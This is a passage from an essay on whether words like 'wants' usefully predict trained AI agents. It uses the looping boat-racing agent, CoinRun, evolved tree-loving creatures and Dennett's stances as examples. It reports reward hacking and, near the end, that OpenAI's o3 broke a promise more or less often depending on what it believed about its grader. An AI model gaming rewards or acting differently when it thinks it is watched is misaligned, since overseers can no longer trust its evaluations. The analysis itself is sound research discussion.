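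Clark offers a related defence of how he talks about newer systems. When someone asked after his speech whether it mattered to his argument that AI systems might really be self-aware, he answered that this was "not load-bearing at all". He is frightened by behaviour that nobody can fully explain or predict, whether it comes from self-awareness or from an odd imitation of a person. This is a reasonable answer about consciousness, but it doesn't settle whether the boat had a goal, because a system can have a goal in the predictive sense without being conscious. If words such as "willing" are meant to help people predict what a system will do, they have to be judged by how well they do that.

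Such descriptions can fail when the game changes. "It wants the coin" described the agents in CoinRun well until researchers moved the coin and the agents ran past it. Christian gives an older example in the podcast. In the early 1990s, Dave Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that inherited their reward functions from their parents with small mutations. Many became attracted to trees, which happened to hide them from predators. "But they didn't know this," Christian says; they only liked being near trees. Over their lives, the creatures got better at getting what their reward functions favoured, and the oldest became so good at staying near trees that they starved because they never left to eat.

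An observer who thought that these creatures wanted to survive would have predicted their behaviour correctly when they were young but wrongly when they were old. Selection favoured the attraction because of its benefit, but that benefit did not guide the creatures. Similarly, training favoured the loop because it earned points, but the boat's key presses may have depended on the sight of a target or the angle of the shoreline.

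Dennett's defenders have a good answer. The observer in the tree example chose the wrong goal, but goals are still useful, since "they like trees" predicts correctly at every age. Likewise, one could say that the CoinRun agents wanted to reach the right-hand end and the boat wanted to hit targets. The intentional stance lets an observer revise the goal until the predictions are correct.

"It wants points", "it likes targets" and "it turns left at this shoreline" all predict that the boat will drive the same laps in the same lagoon. Their predictions would differ only if someone made the targets worthless or moved them, and no known account describes such a test. A writer who names the high score as the boat's goal has therefore picked one of several descriptions that fit equally well. The choice feels natural because OpenAI used the score to measure success.

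Dennett also described a more modest approach, the design stance, in which an observer predicts a device from what it was made to do, without asking what it wants. This is how people expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. For a trained system, the equivalent would be "the boat does what earned points in training". This is nearly as short as "the boat wants points" and makes the same predictions for the lagoon. If the targets became worthless and the boat had a chance to find out, a boat that wanted points should leave, while one that did what had earned points in training would keep circling. The altered Atari games give some reason to expect the second result from agents of this general kind, but they tested other agents.

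Goal language works much better for some trained networks than for the boat. Saying that a Sokoban network "wants the boxes on the targets" correctly predicts that it will solve thousands of levels it wasn't trained on, each needing different moves. A list of responses that worked in training would predict this poorly. The objection is therefore to using words like "wants" before checking what they predict, and the boat is now so famous that many writers no longer feel a need to check.

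Clark asked his audience whether the boat differed from a language model trying to optimise a confusing reward, and answered that it didn't. The comparison is fair as a remark about reward design, because in both cases people train on a measure that only partly captures what they want. But it hides a large difference in behaviour. The boat had no way of taking in information about its grader, whereas changing what OpenAI's o3 believed about its grader changed how often it broke a promise. Describing what o3 believes and seeks therefore helps to predict what it will do.
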